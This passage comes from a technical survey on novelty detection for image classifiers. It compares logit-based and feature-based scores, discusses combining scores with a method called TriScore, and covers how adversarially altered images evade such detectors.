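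Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The linear classifier does not set a true floor, because a distance can separate groups that no straight boundary can, such as two Gaussians with the same centre and different spreads. One of their examples of novelties that cause no doubt is the "striped" class of Textures, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many zebras. Their comparison of the best available scores with the linear classifier also omitted the Mahalanobis score with unit-length features, which Müller and Hein found better than the plain version on nearly all of their ImageNet networks. The unit-length version accepted only 18.4% of NINCO with one large pretrained network.

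The argument still holds, but it applies to every method that sees only familiar data. Without novel data, any score is a guess, but it can work well enough on the novelties a system actually meets. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, presumably because the network learns distinctions that the known classes alone would not require.

Rozumnyi and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They used networks that match images to text, and scored each image by how much of its total similarity went to the names of known classes rather than to a list of other names. For the best network, FPR95 on their 655 lookalikes depended heavily on that list:

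| Other names on the list | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best logit-based score) | 71.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known classes | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each known class, from a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the novelties | 6.0% |

The features contained almost everything needed to recognise these novelties, which counts against the claim that features are the obstacle. But the detector became reliable only after someone specified what the novelties were, as Li, Lu and colleagues would expect.

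Whether a score measures the wrong thing also depends on the decision it is used for. If the aim is to catch wrong labels on familiar inputs, a score that measures doubt between known classes is close to the right one. Paplhám and colleagues found that a method can rank at the top for one such purpose and at the bottom for another, so the purpose has to be decided before the score is tested.

### Combining scores

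If scores based on logits and scores based on features miss different novel inputs, combining them should help. The usual method is to standardise each score and then average the results. Standardising means subtracting the score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on familiar data.

Whether averaging scores helps depends on which of them the novelty changes. Suppose two standardised scores are independent. If a novelty lowers both by 1, each alone has an AUROC of 76% and their average has 84%. If it lowers one by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the first alone has 98% and the average only 93%. A score that ranks novelties the wrong way round harms the average even more, as the equal-weight result in the SABRE experiment shows. Li, Lu and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to MSP and found that this improved results on Textures for some networks but had no clear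 advantage on two other datasets.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals. The first is energy computed after subtracting each class's average logit. The second compares the top logit's lead over the next-highest logits with how fast that lead would shrink if the features changed. The third measures how much flipping or cropping the image changes the class probabilities. The method standardises all three on familiar data and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for a given input.

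TriScore averaged 82.7% AUROC on ordinary novelties across four ImageNet networks, and seven of the 15 other scores did better. Its advantage was on images that an attacker had altered.

### Inputs chosen to look familiar

FPR95 measures how often a detector accepts novel inputs that arrive by chance, but an adversary can choose which inputs to submit and try several. If a detector accepts 35% of novel inputs, someone who tries five unrelated ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through, even without knowing anything about the network.

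An attacker who does know the network can do much better by computing how each pixel value affects the score and shifting every value slightly to raise it. An ImageNet classifier typically receives 150,528 values per image. If each shift adds 0.00002 to the energy score, the score rises by about 3, roughly the gap between the average familiar and novel photographs in the earlier ImageNet example. The original Mahalanobis method shifted pixels in this way to improve detection, and an attacker can use the same step to evade it.

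Gursoy and Mansard ran an easier test, in which they altered familiar images with ten standard attacks that make the classifier choose a wrong label and counted the results as novel. TriScore had the best average AUROC on all four networks, between 62.1% and 72.0%. Even 72.0% is low for a detector, and TriScore's lead over the next best score was at most 1.7 points.

The attacks were also non-adaptive, meaning they were designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the detector. TriScore was not robust when Gursoy and Mansard tried attacks aimed at it. Combining signals makes non-adaptive attacks somewhat easier to detect, but an attacker who knows the combination can target all the signals at once.
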